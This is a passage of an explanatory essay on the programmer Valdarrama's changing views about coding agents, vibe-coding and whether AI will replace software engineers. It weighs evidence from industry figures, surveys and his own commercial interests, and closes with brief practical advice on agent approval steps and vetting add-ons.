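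The slogan leaves open how many engineers companies will employ. If one engineer with an AI tool can do the work of four, a company might keep one and dismiss the other three. A person using AI would then have replaced them, as Valdarrama predicted. He needs further arguments that the profession has a future, and most of those he has made depend on the difference between using a coding agent and vibe-coding.

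A coding agent is a program that gives a language model tools, as Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about such software, explains in *How coding agents work*. The program sends the model a task and a list of actions it can request, such as reading a file, changing it or running the tests. The model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished. Because the results include any error messages, the model can correct many of its own mistakes.

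Valdarrama uses coding agents all day but is scathing about vibe-coding, which means describing software to a model and accepting the code without understanding or checking it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. In March 2025 Valdarrama joked that he charged $1,000 an hour to fix other people's vibe-coded messes. But eight days earlier he had defended a solo developer whose game, built in a week, was earning $100,000 a month, and had mocked experienced game developers for resenting it.

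### His case against replacement

In November 2025 another user told Valdarrama that anyone who understood software architecture could vibe-code enterprise software. He replied that he did understand it, after a long career, and that nobody could vibe-code Salesforce, SAP or anything similarly complex. Companies use Salesforce to keep track of customers and SAP to run their accounts, orders and stock.

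He gave his reasons the next day, writing that vibe-coding a complex application is like entering the Minotaur's labyrinth without Theseus's thread. He said that working features break, the code bloats, and the person goes round in circles with the model. He expects this even with popular technology, and worse results with anything less common.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to change a discount. The agent updates the order page, but the invoices still show the old price because another part of the program calculates them. The owner complains, and the agent fixes the invoices by adding a second copy of the discount rule. Everything now looks right, but the next change has to go in two places and the owner doesn't know that. An engineer who read the code would have moved the rule to one place.

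On 4 February 2026, Valdarrama called it "terrifying" that so many people release AI-generated code without looking at it. One of his examples was the race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Two customers might both buy the last item in stock, for instance, because the program checked the stock for both before recording either sale. A person trying the shop alone would never see the fault. He recommends testing and review, and the post also promoted a product from Qodo that is meant to catch such faults.

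He has also cited a survey in which 68% of developers said they spent more time debugging AI code than writing new code. This is weaker evidence about the quality of the code than it seems, because a developer who lets an agent do nearly all the writing could truthfully give that answer even if the agent seldom made mistakes.

That same February day, he also wrote that most companies "will laugh you out of the room" if you propose replacing people with an unsupervised AI process. He has some standing to say this about customers because he spent years at Levatas, which sold a system built around human review. But four days earlier he had written that most companies have no automated tests and no code review process. If so, many of them lack the checks he says AI-generated code needs, and a company that releases untested code written by people may well release untested code written by an agent.

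In January 2026, Valdarrama asked why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept saying that software engineering was dead while the company was still hiring software engineers. Three weeks later, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, explaining that hiring. Cherny said that someone has to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next, and that "great engineers are more important than ever". This is close to Valdarrama's own view. But Anthropic's vacancies don't refute Amodei's forecast, because a company could need engineers this year and far fewer in five years.

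### How his own work changed

In September 2024 Valdarrama wrote that everyone who claimed AI was all you need to write code was a non-developer with no idea what good software looks like. The next month he posted "Large Language Models don't reason. Thank you Apple", apparently referring to a new study in which Apple researchers found that models did worse on school mathematics problems when a question included an irrelevant detail. By January 2025 he was calling DeepSeek R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step, the best one available.

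His views changed more a year later. On 27 January 2026, he agreed with Karpathy that coding agents had crossed a threshold around December and were transforming software engineering. A week later, he joked about how he reacted whenever Claude Code did something on the first try that he had said was impossible for AI.

On 6 February he estimated that he had gone from about 90% writing code and 10% reviewing it to about 20% writing and 80% reviewing. He added that he still didn't understand what this meant for the future.

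He also gives the model different instructions. His example of the old style was "Rewrite this function using a hash map instead of nested loops." A programmer who gives this instruction has already solved the problem and is leaving only the typing to the model. A hash map stores data so that a program can find an item directly. Finding duplicates among 10,000 customer records takes about 50 million comparisons with nested loops, because the program compares every record with every other one, but only about 10,000 lookups with a hash map.

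A request in the new style was "This function is too slow. Make it faster without changing what it returns." Now the model has to find the solution, and the programmer has to check that the function still returns the same result. The faster version might list the duplicates in a different order, and somebody has to know whether other code relies on the old order. Valdarrama said this kind of request still failed sometimes, but worked far more often than before.

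Valdarrama has found it hard to supervise AI agents. On 12 February he wrote that he had been running four to six of them every day for months and that, 90% of the time, he couldn't remember which was working on what. He added, "Models aren't the bottleneck anymore. I am." The thread went on to recommend Oz, a product for managing agents, but the difficulty he described is a real problem for his argument that people must check what agents produce.

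Valdarrama still insisted that users need to know what they are doing. In early February he wrote that there was "absolutely no chance" of non-developers getting anything of value from a single prompt without significant manual work. He advised Claude Code users to make it describe its approach and wait for approval before writing anything, split up large tasks, and write a test that reproduces a bug before fixing it.

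His most recent detailed statement is a talk, "I'm not writing code anymore—now what?", given on 3 March 2026 at an online event held by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. The title is an exaggeration, since less than three weeks earlier he had said he still wrote a lot of code, mostly things he couldn't describe properly or the model couldn't get right. In the workflow he presented, AI writes the code while developers plan, review and correct its work.

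Sonar's *I'm Not Writing Code Anymore* (2026), a summary of the talk in the company's own words, recommends deciding in advance what counts as done and splitting any task that affects more than three files. It also recommends giving agents some room to experiment on separate copies of the code, where failures do no harm. It advises people to watch closely for subtle bugs and to closely supervise work on security-critical code and complex undocumented logic. The summary also urges caution about using AI to make code faster, the task Valdarrama had used as his own example a month earlier.

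### The case that agents will take over

Amodei's public forecast is more specific than "software engineering is dead". At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He accepted that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions, and thought AI would make them more productive while they still did this work. But he expected AI to take over that work too.

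For some engineers, the prediction about writing code came true roughly on schedule. According to Willison (2025), Cherny reported in December 2025 that Claude Code had written every line of the 259 sets of changes he had contributed in the previous thirty days. Cherny was describing his own product, but engineers elsewhere have since reported much the same. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026) describes leading a team at the video company HeyGen without having written code by hand for at least a year.

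McCreary (2026) goes further in *I don't write code anymore*. After 25 years as a programmer, he barely looks at code, and AI writes, tests and reviews it, a change that took about a year. In late 2025 he was copying snippets over by hand and checking every line. In early 2026 he wrote the tests and had AI write code that passed them, and by spring AI was writing the tests as well. Valdarrama's 20/80 split may therefore be only a stage on the way to letting agents do the reviewing too. Valdarrama has already watched agents do things he had called impossible, so any argument based on their present limits may soon be out of date.

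### Large systems without supervision

The most striking counterexample to his claim about complex software is an emulator that Amazon's AWS released. It imitates many AWS services on a developer's own computer, so the developer can test against them without paying. Willison reports that a huge swarm of AI agents wrote it, making 29,684 commits (saved sets of changes) in the first three weeks. That is about one a minute, day and night, too many for people to have read them all carefully.

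Agents are unusually well suited to building an emulator, because they can compare its answers with those of the real service. They can't check a company's order system this way if half the rules are known only to its staff. But agents could in principle copy much of the behaviour of existing products such as Salesforce and SAP by the same method. Valdarrama's flat "no" therefore seems less likely to be right than it did in November 2025. His narrower claim, that someone who doesn't understand software can't do this, still holds, since AWS knows its own services better than anyone.

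Other evidence suggests that checking code is now the hard part. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have sped up writing and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and so had an interest in that result. AI use also lagged in less common kinds of programming, at least in early 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that had predicted AI would write almost all code, described an engineer programming embedded devices in C and Assembly who still wrote more code by hand than with agents.

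### Deciding what to build and answering for it

In June 2026 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compared software development to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to make, making it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that the other two resist compression and better models alone won't overcome that resistance.

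In February 2026, in a sponsored thread for Trigger.dev, Valdarrama said he had built a couple of dozen agents and only three were in production. He estimated that building an agent was 20% of the work, and that deploying it, handling its failures and keeping it running was the other 80%. By that estimate, a tool that built agents instantly would only cut a 100-hour project to 80 hours.

Agents can also help with the 80%. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to using its models throughout software development, warns that once code is quick to write, planning, review and deployment become the bottleneck because they still run at human speed. Anthropic wants people to stay involved, but the bottleneck gives companies a reason to automate those steps, and McCreary has already handed review to AI.

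Responsibility is harder to hand over to AI. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that people can't leave understanding software to AI, because they can't take responsibility for software they don't understand. He makes exceptions for prototypes and for software people write for themselves, but not for systems that customers depend on. Russo still reads the changes and checks the outcome. If an agent sends out 10,000 wrong invoices, the customers will want a person at the company to explain and fix the mistake.

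That person doesn't have to be a software engineer, though. Product managers already talk to customers and decide what to build, two of the jobs on Cherny's list. Valdarrama wrote in November 2025 that anyone who could find a company's tedious work and automate it would make a lot of money, and that nobody cared what programming language they used. The number of jobs for programmers could fall even if human judgment remains essential.

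### Cheaper software and the demand for engineers

If AI agents triple each engineer's output, companies will need the same number of engineers only if they want three times as much software. Valdarrama thinks there is plenty left to do. In January 2026 he described a "massive" market for people who could give companies basics such as automated tests and a way to undo a faulty release. He also ridicules the idea that ordinary people will build their own applications, saying that nobody's mother will use AI to make a grocery app whenever she needs one.

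Ewerlöf, by contrast, calls personal software a growing category and expects the price of most software to collapse. If the price fell by 80% and customers bought three times as much, software companies would earn 40% less. They could then be busier and still have less money to spend on engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is already enough evidence to reject the prediction that massive layoffs will follow once AI reaches some level of ability. Even without layoffs, companies could keep their experienced staff and stop hiring beginners. Anthropic's vacancies don't rule that out, because a fast-growing AI company hires for reasons many other employers don't share. Employment figures that separate beginners from experienced engineers would test this.

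Valdarrama earns money from the view that AI won't replace engineers. On 1 February 2026, the day before a new run of ml.school began, he advertised it by writing "If you think AI will replace engineers don't join." People who expected their profession to disappear would have little reason to pay to get better at it. His sponsored posts for AI tools also give him a reason to praise agents, so he profits most if agents are very good but still need engineers. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since companies will pay more for an agent that can do an engineer's whole job.

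### Agent safety and open models

Valdarrama's writing about safety is mostly practical advice for people who use agents. He recommends an approval step before an agent acts, as with an agent that researches AI topics, sends a summary of ideas to Slack and waits for the user to approve them. He doesn't always include this step. Six days earlier, in his sponsored thread for Apify, he had suggested having Claude Code find jobs on LinkedIn, adapt the user's CV to each one and apply automatically.

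He is also wary of what agents can access. In February 2026 he told users of OpenClaw, formerly clawdbot, to scan every skill (an add-on that gives an agent new abilities) before installing it. He warned that such agents have access to files, data and outside tools and "don't ask for permission". The post promoted a scanner from Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus. He had earlier recommended running the agent on a rented server rather than the user's own computer. This protects the files on that computer, but not an email account the user connects to the agent.

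He has supported open models more consistently. In February 2025 he complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had trained their models on his website, videos and code, and then accused other people of stealing from them. He wrote that he was rooting for free and open-source models "to be the last ones standing". A year later he praised an open-source coding agent because it didn't tie users to a single model. His consulting also gives him a business interest in open models.

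Valdarrama warns that AI companies sell access below cost, and that people who have "outsourced their thinking" will be helpless when the subsidies end. A company that runs an open model itself still has to pay for the chips, but no supplier can withdraw the model or raise the price of using it.

LunarCrush's collection, which holds only a small part of his posts, contains no developed position on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation. He joked about the alarm over the talking robot in 2023 and supports open models, but he doesn't say there what rules, if any, he would want for them.
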